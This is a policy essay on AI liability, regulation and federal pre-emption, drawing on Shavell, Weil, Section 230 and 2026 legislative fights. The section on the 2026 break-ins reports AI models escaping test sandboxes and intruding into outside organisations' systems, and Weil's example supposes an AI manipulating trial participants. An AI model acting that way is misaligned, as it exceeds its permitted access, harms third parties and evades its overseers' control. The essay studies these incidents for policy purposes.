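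Among Shavell's examples of risks that suit liability is cutting down a tree near a neighbour's garage. The man cutting it down knows the tree better than any agency would, he can probably afford to repair the garage, and the neighbour will easily work out who did it. Liability suits asbestos and nuclear power less well, because the harm can exceed everything the company owns, and a cancer may appear decades after the exposure and have several possible causes. Governments regulate both heavily. Shavell cautiously suggested that societies had chosen between liability and regulation roughly as his conditions recommend.

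### What the company saves and what society saves

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell put everything except administrative costs into algebra. A company spends x on care, which covers any precaution, and the more it spends, the lower the probability p(x) of an accident. An accident does harm worth H. Society is best off when the cost of care plus the expected harm is as small as possible, so it wants to minimise

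x + p(x)·H

The company has assets A, and q is the probability that it will have to pay if it does harm. It therefore minimises

x + p(x)·q·min(H, A)

where min(H, A) means whichever of H and A is smaller. If q is 1 and the company can pay for all the harm, the two formulas are identical, and liability alone produces the right amount of care. Otherwise the company takes too little.

An invented example shows how large the gap can be. A developer with $100 billion in assets is about to release a model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe costing $500 billion. A court would certainly make the developer pay, so q is 1. A $1 billion precaution would cut the chance of catastrophe to 0.5%.

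| | Society | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in a catastrophe | $500 billion | $100 billion |
| Expected loss without the precaution (1%) | $5 billion | $1 billion |
| Expected loss with the precaution (0.5%) | $2.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Saving from the precaution | $2.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Saving minus the $1 billion cost | +$1.5 billion | −$0.5 billion |

The developer declines the precaution because it has only $100 billion to lose in a catastrophe, and the precaution would be worthwhile only if it had at least $200 billion to lose. Its decision would be the same whether the damage was $500 billion or $5 trillion, since its own loss would still be $100 billion. Liability still does some good, because the developer would take the same precaution if it cost $400 million.

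Rules also fall short in the model, because the regulator can't observe how dangerous each company is and has to set one standard for all of them. In Shavell's numerical example, companies could each do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and the best single rule makes every one of them spend $86.12 on care, which is too much for the safer half and too little for the more dangerous half. Liability alone did better than the rule when each company had $80,000 in assets and victims sued 90% of the time, but the rule did better when each had $60,000 and victims sued half the time.

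For the richer companies, combining liability with a safety rule worked even better. The regulator could lower its standard to $70, because the prospect of lawsuits led most companies to spend more than that. For the poorer companies, adding liability to the rule brought no improvement. In the published version, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell concluded that using both liability and regulation is generally best.

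### Full immunity

Immunity from lawsuits sets q to zero, so the expected payment drops out of the company's formula and only x remains. The company then spends least by taking no care, and the developer in the example would refuse the precaution even if it cost a dollar.

Section 230 brings q, the chance of being sued, close to zero for harm done by users' posts. Platforms have still spent heavily on moderation because users and advertisers dislike abuse, and Shavell's model leaves out customers who might go elsewhere. The model also assumes that a careful company faces less legal risk than a careless one, but Prodigy's moderation had raised its q. Congress removed that penalty for being careful when it passed Section 230.

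AI developers don't have the same case for immunity that online platforms had. The closest parallel to Prodigy's problem is that a developer's own safety tests can become evidence against it, but a court may also find a developer negligent for not testing. Immunity for AI developers would also often leave the victim with nobody to sue.

### Platforms, chatbots and catastrophes

Shavell's conditions for choosing between lawsuits and advance rules lead to different conclusions for the harms that platforms and chatbots have already caused and for the catastrophes some people fear from frontier AI, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help.

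| | Platform harms | Chatbot harms | Catastrophic frontier AI harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the risk? | The company, from data on its users | The company, which holds the conversations | The developer knows most, but nobody knows the probability |
| Can the company pay? | The largest can | The largest can, but a small app maker may not | Probably not in full |
| Will anyone sue? | Seldom successfully until the 2020s | Often, if the victim or family can see the conversation | Perhaps not, if victims can't trace the cause or courts have stopped working |
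| What would rules cost to run? | A lot, if they covered every forum | A lot, if they covered every product | Little compared with the harm, since there are few developers |

Liability worked poorly for platforms mainly because they were unlikely to be sued. Section 230 blocked many claims, and much of the harm was spread too thinly to support one. A slight fall in the mood of millions of students may add up to a great deal of unhappiness, but hardly any student could have won damages for it. State attorneys general got around this by suing on behalf of the public, and Meta can afford what they won. Shavell's conditions therefore supported exposing platforms to more lawsuits, and the case for licensing them was weak.

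Chatbot injuries are closer to the tree and garage examples, because a family that finds its son's conversations knows which company to sue. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) counts a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress or public danger. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, according to Rinkerman's *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (2026). That January, the parties to a Colorado case against Character Technologies over a young person's suicide told the court they had agreed in principle to settle.

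Falsehoods told in private are an exception. If a chatbot tells a customer that the baker puts chalk in her flour, the customer may buy bread elsewhere, and the baker will never learn why.

The value of q also depends on whether a plaintiff who finds the right defendant can win. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely under current law to make AI developers pay regardless of fault. Plaintiffs will therefore have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is hard while the norms for reasonable care are still forming. Anat Lior of Drexel University is more hopeful. She points out that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the software.

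Negligence law also tends to ignore whether a developer should have released a model at all. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, compares this to driving. After a collision, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to everyone else on the road. A developer that ran all the standard tests could likewise escape liability even if its engineers doubted that the safeguards would work.

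The limit on what a company can pay matters most in a catastrophe. The largest technology companies are worth trillions of dollars, far more than the developer in the invented example, but much of that value would disappear once investors saw the damage. Companies can also shift the risk to a business with fewer assets. When the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 effectively removed dollar limits on liability for spills, some oil companies announced that they would carry less oil to America in ships they owned or managed. An AI company could move its most dangerous work to a small subsidiary or pay a contractor to do it.

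### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations, as it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, and most of the time they mistook the real systems for part of the exercise.

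Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the break-in, so there was almost no chance of a lawsuit until Anthropic reviewed its own records and told them. But a company that expects to pay for whatever it discovers has some reason not to look, as Wilkinson argued about online services in *Zeran*. Liability would work better here alongside a duty to keep and check such records, but that duty would be a rule set before harm occurs.

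The incidents also weaken the assumption that developers know their own risks. Neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew that the machines could reach the internet. Anthropic says that checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the tests would have revealed the problem sooner. A regulator could require either precaution without knowing how to train a frontier model.

But regulators can misjudge what to ask for. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that the Act's main definition of a serious incident probably misses the Hugging Face break-in. "Serious harm to property" seems to mean damage to physical objects, and the models damaged none. The European Commission has tried to use its guidelines to work around the gap.

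The disclosures may make it easier for later victims to win lawsuits. Negligence law generally holds a company liable only for the kinds of harm it could have foreseen. Early in 2026, a developer could perhaps have argued that a model breaking into a stranger's computers during a test was too remote a possibility to plan for, but that argument is now much harder to make. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident.

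Criminal law is a poor substitute for civil suits. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled on an AI shopping assistant that Amazon wanted to keep off its website. It held that under the federal hacking law the assistant "is a tool, not a person", and that the user who gave it the task was the one gaining access. Techdirt reports a general view that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is likely to face charges, partly because the law requires intent and no human decided to break in. A negligence claim doesn't require intent, but it does require a victim with a loss.

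### Harm that no court can repair

Shavell's model treats harm as a sum of money that someone can pay back, at least in part, but some harm is irreversible. Weil observes that nobody would be left to sue over human extinction, and that a smaller catastrophe could leave a country without working courts. In either case, q in the formula would be zero, however strict the law was.

Irreversibility also prevents people from learning by trial and error. Courts and insurers know a lot about careful driving because they have seen millions of crashes. Nobody can build a similar record of catastrophes if the first one is ruinous. Some decisions in AI are irreversible even before any harm occurs. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't get the copies back if it later finds that the model is dangerous. Irreversibility is therefore the most serious objection to permissionless innovation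 in frontier AI.

There are two good replies. First, delay can also be irreversible, since a patient may die waiting for a treatment that a better model would have helped to find. Second, the argument needs more than a conceivable catastrophe, or it would justify banning almost anything. In the invented example, the $1 billion precaution is worth taking only if it cuts the probability of catastrophe by at least 0.2 percentage points. Someone who thinks the whole risk is one in a thousand should reject it, because even removing the risk completely would save only $500 million in expected losses. Much of the disagreement about ex ante rules is about how much they would reduce the probability of catastrophe.

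### Making developers pay for near misses

Weil accepts that ordinary damages can't deter the largest harms, but he thinks lawmakers can fix liability law rather than replace it. He would start with strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American law already applies this rule to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers.

The Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from technology, published a model bill along these lines in July 2026. The bill, set out in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would make frontier developers strictly liable for events that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500, cause at least $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupt critical infrastructure. A developer could not defend itself by saying that the model had acted on its own.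 BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025) lists a New York bill, in committee since January 2026, that would impose strict liability for injuries to people who weren't using the model.

Strict liability raises q, because victims no longer have to prove what happened inside a laboratory they can't see. But it doesn't help when the developer has too little money to pay for the harm. In the invented example, q is already 1 and the developer still declines the precaution.

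For that problem, Weil proposes punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. He would use them when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been much worse. He gives an example in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024):

1. An AI system running a drug trial tricks and pressures people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. Ordinary damages come to $10 million.
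2. The jury finds that releasing the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk was $2 billion.
3. The court adds the $2 billion as punitive damages, so each participant receives $20 million as well as the $100,000.

The company pays for the risk while it still has the money. This can close the gap in Shavell's model if near misses are frequent enough. Suppose the developer in the earlier example could expect 40 near misses for every catastrophe, and each near miss would cost it $10 billion in punitive damages. Its expected payments would then equal society's expected loss of $5 billion. It would take the precaution, provided this prevented near misses as well as catastrophes.

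Weil acknowledges that much depends on that frequency. He calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harm 1,000 times greater than the most insurance could pay. If there are only ten, punitive damages probably won't be enough. The legal obstacles are also large. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and in 2003 the U.S. Supreme Court said that few awards above nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. In Weil's example, punitive damages are 200 times the ordinary damages. A legislature could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness by statute, but not the constitutional limit.

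The 2026 incidents offer mixed evidence for Weil's proposal. Near misses seem to happen. Three state legislators called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot", according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that OpenAI has since admitted its agents also got into a non-public Australian government portal. But Weil's scheme needs a plaintiff, and the victims Anthropic reached had not noticed an intruder or a loss. His punitive damages ease the problem of payment, but they make the scheme depend even more on somebody suing.

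### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could find neither an insurer nor enough capital of its own would not be allowed to release the model. He admits the insurance requirement is partly an ex ante rule.

Insurance helps pay for harm, up to the limit of the policy. It may also improve knowledge of the risk, because an insurer has to estimate the risk before anything goes wrong and is less likely than the developer to be overoptimistic about the product. If the developer in the example had to buy another $100 billion of cover, and the insurer cut the premium to reflect the lower risk, the precaution would save the developer $1 billion in total, just enough to cover its cost.

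Whether compulsory liability insurance makes developers more careful depends on the insurer checking what they do. In *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, Shavell discusses an old worry that insurance undermines the law by sparing people the cost of the harm they do. If the insurer charges careful and careless developers the same premium, compulsory insurance could leave them less careful than before.

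Insurers may also be unwilling to sell this cover. They appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risks from their policies, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). Anthropic warned in its October 2026 prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity, and insurance had not fully paid for the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). If no insurer would sell the cover, Weil's requirement would effectively ban every developer without enough capital to cover itself.

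Some people would rather have the government make AI insurable. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposes policies to build up the AI insurance market and presents insurance as a way to speed up adoption. In 1957, Congress required insurance for nuclear power and capped the industry's liability, leaving the public to bear losses above the cap. Weil rejects this approach for AI. He argues that a cap helps victims get compensated but removes the developer's reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

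### What regulators know

The best argument against setting rules before harm occurs is that regulators know less than developers, though this concerns only the condition on knowledge. Weil argues that a government agency can make companies adopt well-established precautions, but nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, so the agency has no list of sufficient precautions to require. A company that will have to pay for accidents has a reason to look for better precautions. Weil concedes that a jury would also have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe to set punitive damages, but it would do so later than a regulator and with a specific failure to learn from.

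Shavell's argument is weaker for frontier developers than for the rest of the industry. In his model, a uniform rule does badly because companies differ and the regulator can't tell them apart. That describes the thousands of businesses that build on AI models well, from medical billing to bakery websites. But only a few companies train frontier models, and an agency could study each one.

A developer can know its model better than anyone else and still misjudge the risk. Shavell extended his analysis to companies that underestimate a danger, and found that the case for rules is stronger if the regulator judges the danger more accurately than they do. Competition makes such mistakes more likely to matter. If five developers could each release a similar model but judge its dangers differently, the most optimistic will probably release first.

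### Resilience

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that both tools focus too much on the companies that make AI. They argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that the main defence against catastrophe should be resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They develop the point in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The techniques for building advanced models are widely known, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. Restrictions on the leading developers therefore delay the spread of advanced capabilities by a few months at most, and a government that wanted a longer delay would have to keep extending its control over research and publication.

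They would instead focus on protecting the targets of attacks. Computer worms once did billions of dollars of damage, and the response was to improve software, pay people who reported flaws and install fixes faster, without restricting access to computers. For biological weapons, they recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker had used AI.

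In Shavell's terms, resilience mostly reduces H. If better defences cut the harm in the invented example from $500 billion to $100 billion, the developer could pay for all of the damage, and liability would again give it the right incentive. Resilience also works when nobody can identify the culprit or bring a lawsuit, and it doesn't require a regulator to understand how a model works internally.

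The 2026 break-ins partly support this view. Anthropic's models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, so ordinary security would have stopped some of what they did. OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown flaw, which is harder to prepare for.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that hospitals, schools and power grids are poorly defended and that the American government has a poor record of this kind of work. They also accept that testing before release could give defenders useful time. A larger problem is that hospitals and taxpayers would pay for resilience, while the developer that created the risk would have no more reason to reduce it. Resilience is also not always light-touch. Compulsory screening of DNA orders, for example, is a rule set before harm occurs, though it applies to a different industry.

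### The cost of delay

Precautions take time as well as money, and x should include the value of what is lost to the delay. Suppose the $1 billion precaution in the invented example also delayed the model by six months, and the public lost $2 billion in benefits as a result. The precaution would then cost $3 billion in total and save only $2.5 billion, so society would be right to decline it.

Supporters of light rules can point to real losses of this kind. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the American government tried to restrict encryption software, which became the basis of online banking and shopping after the restrictions were lifted. Weil says that federal regulation almost entirely stifled nuclear power in America, although nuclear plants have proved much safer than coal or gas plants. Rising construction costs and slower growth in electricity demand also contributed.

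Liability can also delay releases, because a developer that fears ruinous damages will wait, so delay alone is no reason to prefer courts to regulators. The advantage of liability is that it lets the developer weigh the benefits of each model against the risk. Weil expects the developer to hold back only when the likely harm begins to rival the benefits. That is reasonable when the developer can pay for the harm, and Weil would add subsidies where a model does good that its developer can't charge for. But if a catastrophe would cause more harm than the developer's assets could cover, the developer would bear only part of that harm, while waiting would still lose it sales, so it will tend to release too soon.

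## Early rules, late rules and who may make them

A legislature that waits to regulate a technology learns more about it, but by then the technology may be hard to change. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it became known as Collingridge's dilemma. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, and by the time everybody can see the need, change has become slow and expensive.

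Lead in petrol was one of his examples. Refiners began adding it in the 1920s to stop engines knocking. Car makers then designed engines for leaded fuel, and oil companies built refineries to produce it. When evidence grew that lead harmed people's health, governments could not ban it without making both industries replace a lot of equipment.

Collingridge expected most forecasts to fail, and recommended choices whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct easily. He did not conclude that governments should always act early.

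A separate difficulty, the pacing problem, is that technology changes faster than law. Even a legislature that knew exactly what to do about AI might need years to pass a statute. Faster lawmaking would not resolve Collingridge's dilemma, because legislators might still not know what to put in the statute.

Both sides of the argument about light-touch regulation accept these facts. Thierer concludes that governments should write few early rules, because such rules will probably be wrong and soon out of date. His opponents conclude that governments should act before the industry becomes too powerful to regulate. Choosing between them requires judging which mistake would be easier to undo, regulating too early or waiting too long.

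### Carson's "meta-law"

Section 230 is hard to place on either side because it was itself an early rule. Congress barred people from suing online services over their users' posts before it saw how the internet would develop.

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws. He testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on 18 March 2026, at a hearing for the thirtieth anniversary of Section 230. In *Testimony of Brad R. Carson* (2026), he called Section 230 a "meta-law", meaning a law that settles who will govern an industry rather than how. He said that in 1996 only 7% of Americans had internet access and Google did not exist. He warned that "the first meta-law often becomes the last major law", since those who gain power under it can block attempts to correct it.

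Carson described two kinds of stagnation that followed. Courts stopped developing rules on when a platform should pay for harm, because they dismissed the cases that would have let them do so. Legislatures stalled too, because Section 230 displaced state laws before anyone could test them and Congress could not agree on how to change the statute. He did not decide whether Congress had written a bad statute or judges had misread a good one, because either way the result had proved nearly impossible to correct.

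Congress has tried repeatedly to change Section 230. Consumer Reports' *CR's Section 230 2020 Legislative Round-Up* describes the number of bills that year as unprecedented. Members of both parties introduced seven more between January and mid-March 2021 (Reason, 2021). According to *What Has Congress Been Doing on Section 230?* (Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, 2025), interest then faded for a few years, but members made another ten proposals in the first months of 2025. Lawfare's *Section 230 Legislation Tracker* sorts the bills into five types, from outright repeal to laws that leave the text alone and work around it.

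Only FOSTA, in 2018, directly narrowed the protection. The Take It Down Act of 2025 narrowed it indirectly by requiring platforms to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent.

In 2025 Senators Lindsey Graham, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, planned to force a decision with a bill under which Section 230 would expire on 1 January 2027 unless Congress replaced it. They later introduced a repeal bill, and two House members introduced their own, according to Public Knowledge's *119th Congress How Do the Section 230 Reform Proposals Rate*. By early December 2026 Congress had passed neither a repeal nor a replacement.

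The record therefore supports Carson's claim that the law is hard to change more clearly than it supports his explanation. Brookings' *Legislative efforts and policy frameworks within the Section 230 debate* attributes the difficulty to reformers' lack of common goals. Democrats have mostly complained that platforms leave up too much harmful material, and Republicans that platforms take down too much, so a bill that satisfies one party tends to worsen the problem the other sees. When the two parties did agree, over sex trafficking, Congress passed FOSTA with little opposition.

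Courts have also helped with the correction by letting claims about social media design go to trial. That took about two decades, so Carson is right about the delay but not entirely right about the permanence.

Changing a federal statute requires passing another one, which both chambers must approve and the president can veto. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. If Section 230 lasted because of these hurdles, a strict early law could last just as long.

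### Detailed rules can last too long as well

American communications law is the obvious example. In his Brookings paper on the 1996 telecommunications law, Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, warns that lawmakers tend to define the future by what they know today. Before 1996, federal law regulated telephone service, broadcasting and cable separately, as different technologies with different purposes. These categories made less and less sense once any digital network could carry calls, films and text.

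Wheeler praises the 1996 law because Congress didn't try to predict the technology. Congress aimed the law at companies that controlled something their competitors needed, and left the details to the Commission, which took more than 100 actions to carry it out. He wants a similar approach to AI, with an expert agency that first makes the owners of chips, cloud services and models deal fairly with other companies, and then supervises safety. His account of the law therefore supports avoiding detailed early rules, but it isn't a case against acting early.

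Even the 1996 law kept one troublesome distinction, treating a "telecommunications service" much more strictly than an "information service" when broadband could plausibly be either. The Commission put cable broadband in the lenient category in 2002 and, under Wheeler, moved broadband to the strict one in 2015. It reversed itself in 2017 and again in 2024, before a federal appeals court rejected the strict classification in January 2025. By then, lawyers had argued for more than twenty years over two definitions that Congress wrote when most internet users had dial-up connections.

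The European Union had a similar problem with AI. The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 sorted AI systems mainly by use and placed the heaviest duties on uses such as hiring and credit scoring. OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months later. A model that can write a poem, screen job applicants and fix software has no single use, so legislators had to add separate rules for general-purpose models while negotiating the Act.

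The Act became law in 2024. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone most of the duties on high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready.

Colorado went further, passing a broad AI law in 2024, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements.

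These cases support Thierer's view that lawmakers predict badly, but they also suggest that strict early rules may be easier to correct than early protections. Colorado rewrote its law in two years, while Section 230 has lasted thirty. One likely reason is that a few large companies bear the cost of a strict rule and will lobby hard to loosen it, while the people who would gain from narrowing an immunity are scattered, and many don't know they will ever need to sue.

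This is only a tendency. Strict rules also gain defenders, such as established companies that have already paid to comply and want newcomers to face the same expense.

### Regulatory debt

A government that passes no new law for a new technology has to govern it with laws written for other purposes and other industries. As it does so, it builds up what *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) calls "regulatory debt". The idea comes from software, where in 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham used "debt" to describe shortcuts that let a team finish a product on time but make each later change harder.

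Their main example is from June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock (2026) explains in *Congress Should Do Something*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, that in practice the company had to withdraw the model from the public altogether. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations.

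Bullock objects that the government seemed surprised, gave Anthropic no due process and used powers not designed for AI models, though he takes no side on whether its order to the company was wise. The episode is awkward for supporters of a light touch because officials intervened even without a statute on frontier AI, and did so abruptly, without the notice and appeals that a statute could have required.

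Ramzanali and Lenhart think rules for a few frontier developers may be necessary but will not be enough, since AI companies depend on data, cloud services, search engines and app stores that Congress never properly regulated. They want a new agency to enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection.

The idea of debt fits some old laws better than others. Export controls are poorly suited to a chatbot that anyone can use. But general laws against deception have adapted well to social media, as the New Mexico case against Meta showed, and it would be odd to count them as debt. If Congress created an agency, it would also be deciding who should govern AI before knowing what AI will become, so the proposal is a meta-law in Carson's sense. It differs from Section 230 because an agency can change its own rules without waiting for Congress.

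### How Congress displaced state law on the internet

In the United States, the power to govern a technology is largely divided between Congress and the states. Congress can pre-empt state rules on any subject within its powers, and it has done so several times for the internet, with quite different results.

Section 230 bars claims under any state law inconsistent with it. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of October 1998 stopped states and cities from introducing taxes on internet access, and from taxing online trade in ways that they did not tax other trade. Many online sellers did not collect sales tax because of a 1992 Supreme Court decision about a mail-order company, which the Court overruled in 2018. People often mistakenly think the Act exempted online shopping from that tax. Neither law replaced the state rules or taxes it blocked with a federal duty or tax.

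Two other laws did set a federal standard. The children's privacy law of 1998 pre-empted inconsistent state laws, but it imposed duties of its own and allowed state attorneys general to enforce them. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 displaced most state laws on commercial email, including a California law, about to take effect, that would have required companies to get people's consent before emailing them. The federal law was weaker, because it let companies send the emails until the recipient asked them to stop.

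The argument for a single national market is strong for anything delivered online, because a website or an AI model is available in every state at once. Its owner can either adapt it to fifty sets of rules or follow the strictest set everywhere, which lets the legislators of one large state make policy for people who never voted for them. Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* presents the bill as setting a single standard for how companies develop models while still letting states protect children.

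Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, but its law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for the auditors. Bullock expects auditors to compete by being lenient, since developers will choose and pay them. He argues that a federal department that has run complex programmes for decades would have the capacity to license auditors and set minimum requirements.

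Carson, by contrast, argues that states have stepped in for twenty years while Congress did little about technology. The burden of a patchwork of state laws also depends on how much the laws differ. Bullock finds that the transparency rules for frontier developers in California, New York and Illinois are substantially identical, so a company that complies with one has done most of the work of complying with the others.

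### The dispute over state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws specific to AI. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, that removed the moratorium. She wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices.

*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans were seeking support for similar language by November. When Congress again did not pass such a measure, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme.

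The order could not cancel a state law, as EPIC's president, Alan Butler, pointed out at the time. A president can ask judges to strike down a state law, and can attach conditions to funding where Congress allows it, but only Congress, or an agency using power that Congress gave it, can pre-empt state law. The order did not much deter states, which were increasingly regulating AI six months later, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026).

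The Federal Trade Commission tried another route on 1 July 2026, when it asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly pre-empt a state law like Colorado's where the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the Commission has no authority to pre-empt state law. By late November, neither the task force's work nor the Commission's theory had led to a court ruling that settled the matter. Colorado had rewritten its law before any judge ruled on challenges from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

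In March, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the first bipartisan response, a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have pre-empted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, the largest developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, accept outside audits and report serious incidents to the federal government.

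Carson's group ran advertisements against the draft in Trahan's state, and he said the draft turned a minimum standard for state laws into a federal maximum. The sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July (Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

The White House was also negotiating a trade with senators led by Blackburn. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety laws*, describes an offer of three years of pre-emption in return for the Kids Online Safety Act, a requirement to verify users' ages, and the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people against unauthorised digital copies of their voice or likeness. That last act would have given Blackburn a national version of the protection she had defended for Tennessee's musicians. Free-speech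 groups objected to the package.

None of this produced a statute. Eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer, But None Has Reached the House Floor*).

By October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had published a framework for frontier AI. In response, Londono of the Cato Institute insisted on pre-emption, arguing that experience with other digital technologies has shown a patchwork of rules to be costly, confusing and self-defeating.

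Privacy is probably the best example of such a patchwork. About twenty states have passed general privacy laws, and companies find the differences expensive. A bipartisan federal privacy bill stalled in 2022, partly because Californians feared that pre-emption would weaken their state's law. Insisting on pre-emption can therefore block a national law and leave the patchwork in place.

Trahan has since changed her position. On 19 November she published a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which would override state laws less protective than the federal one and leave more protective ones in place. Obernolte has not joined it, though the two are still talking. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious bills on frontier AI as of 4 December, none of which would displace stronger state laws. None has passed, and no federal statute yet pre-empts state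 AI laws as a class. Democrats will control both houses from January.

### What takes the place of a displaced law

The effect of pre-emption depends on what Congress puts in place of the state law it removes, though people on both sides often argue as if the effect were always the same.

| Measure | State rules displaced | Federal duties in their place |
|---|---|---|
| Section 230 (1996) | Claims that treat a service as the publisher of users' posts | None |
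| Internet Tax Freedom Act (1998) | Taxes on internet access, and discriminatory taxes on online trade | None |
| CAN-SPAM Act (2003) | Most laws on commercial email | Weaker duties than California's |
| AI moratorium (2025, rejected) | Most laws specific to AI | Essentially none |
| White House offer (June 2026) | State AI laws | Duties mostly on other subjects |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | Laws specifically regulating model development | Safety frameworks, audits and incident reports |
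| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | New duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | Duties on the same subjects |
| FRONTIER Act (November 2026 revision) | Laws less protective than the bill | Duties on the same subjects |

Carson's comparison with Section 230 is accurate for the moratorium, which would have left a gap for ten years. The White House offer would have left much the same gap. Congress would have passed new laws in return, but a law on children's use of social media would not replace a state's rules on testing frontier models.

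However, Carson went too far when he told senators that the pre-emption proposals made so far amounted to immunity, and that pre-emption without a federal framework would stop states from applying their own liability law to AI. Even the moratorium exempted generally applicable laws, such as negligence. The June draft expressly preserved common law claims, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. Under either, courts could have continued to decide when an AI company must pay for harm. His criticism better describes the effect on state legislatures, which would have lost the power to write new rules.

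The June draft combined the two kinds of pre-emption. It would have replaced state duties on frontier safety with similar federal ones, which state attorneys general could still have enforced. Bullock calls this "one-to-one" pre-emption and considers it a reasonable compromise. But Trahan's office acknowledged that the draft would also displace a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. No equivalent federal duty would have replaced it. The nearest substitute was a pilot programme to design a template for documenting models and data.

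Bullock also doubted that judges would have limited the draft's pre-emption to frontier safety laws. No existing pre-emption statute uses the words "specifically regulating", so nobody could be sure how broadly they applied. He thought the draft's federal safety provisions were the best so far, but judged it harmful overall because of its pre-emption clause.

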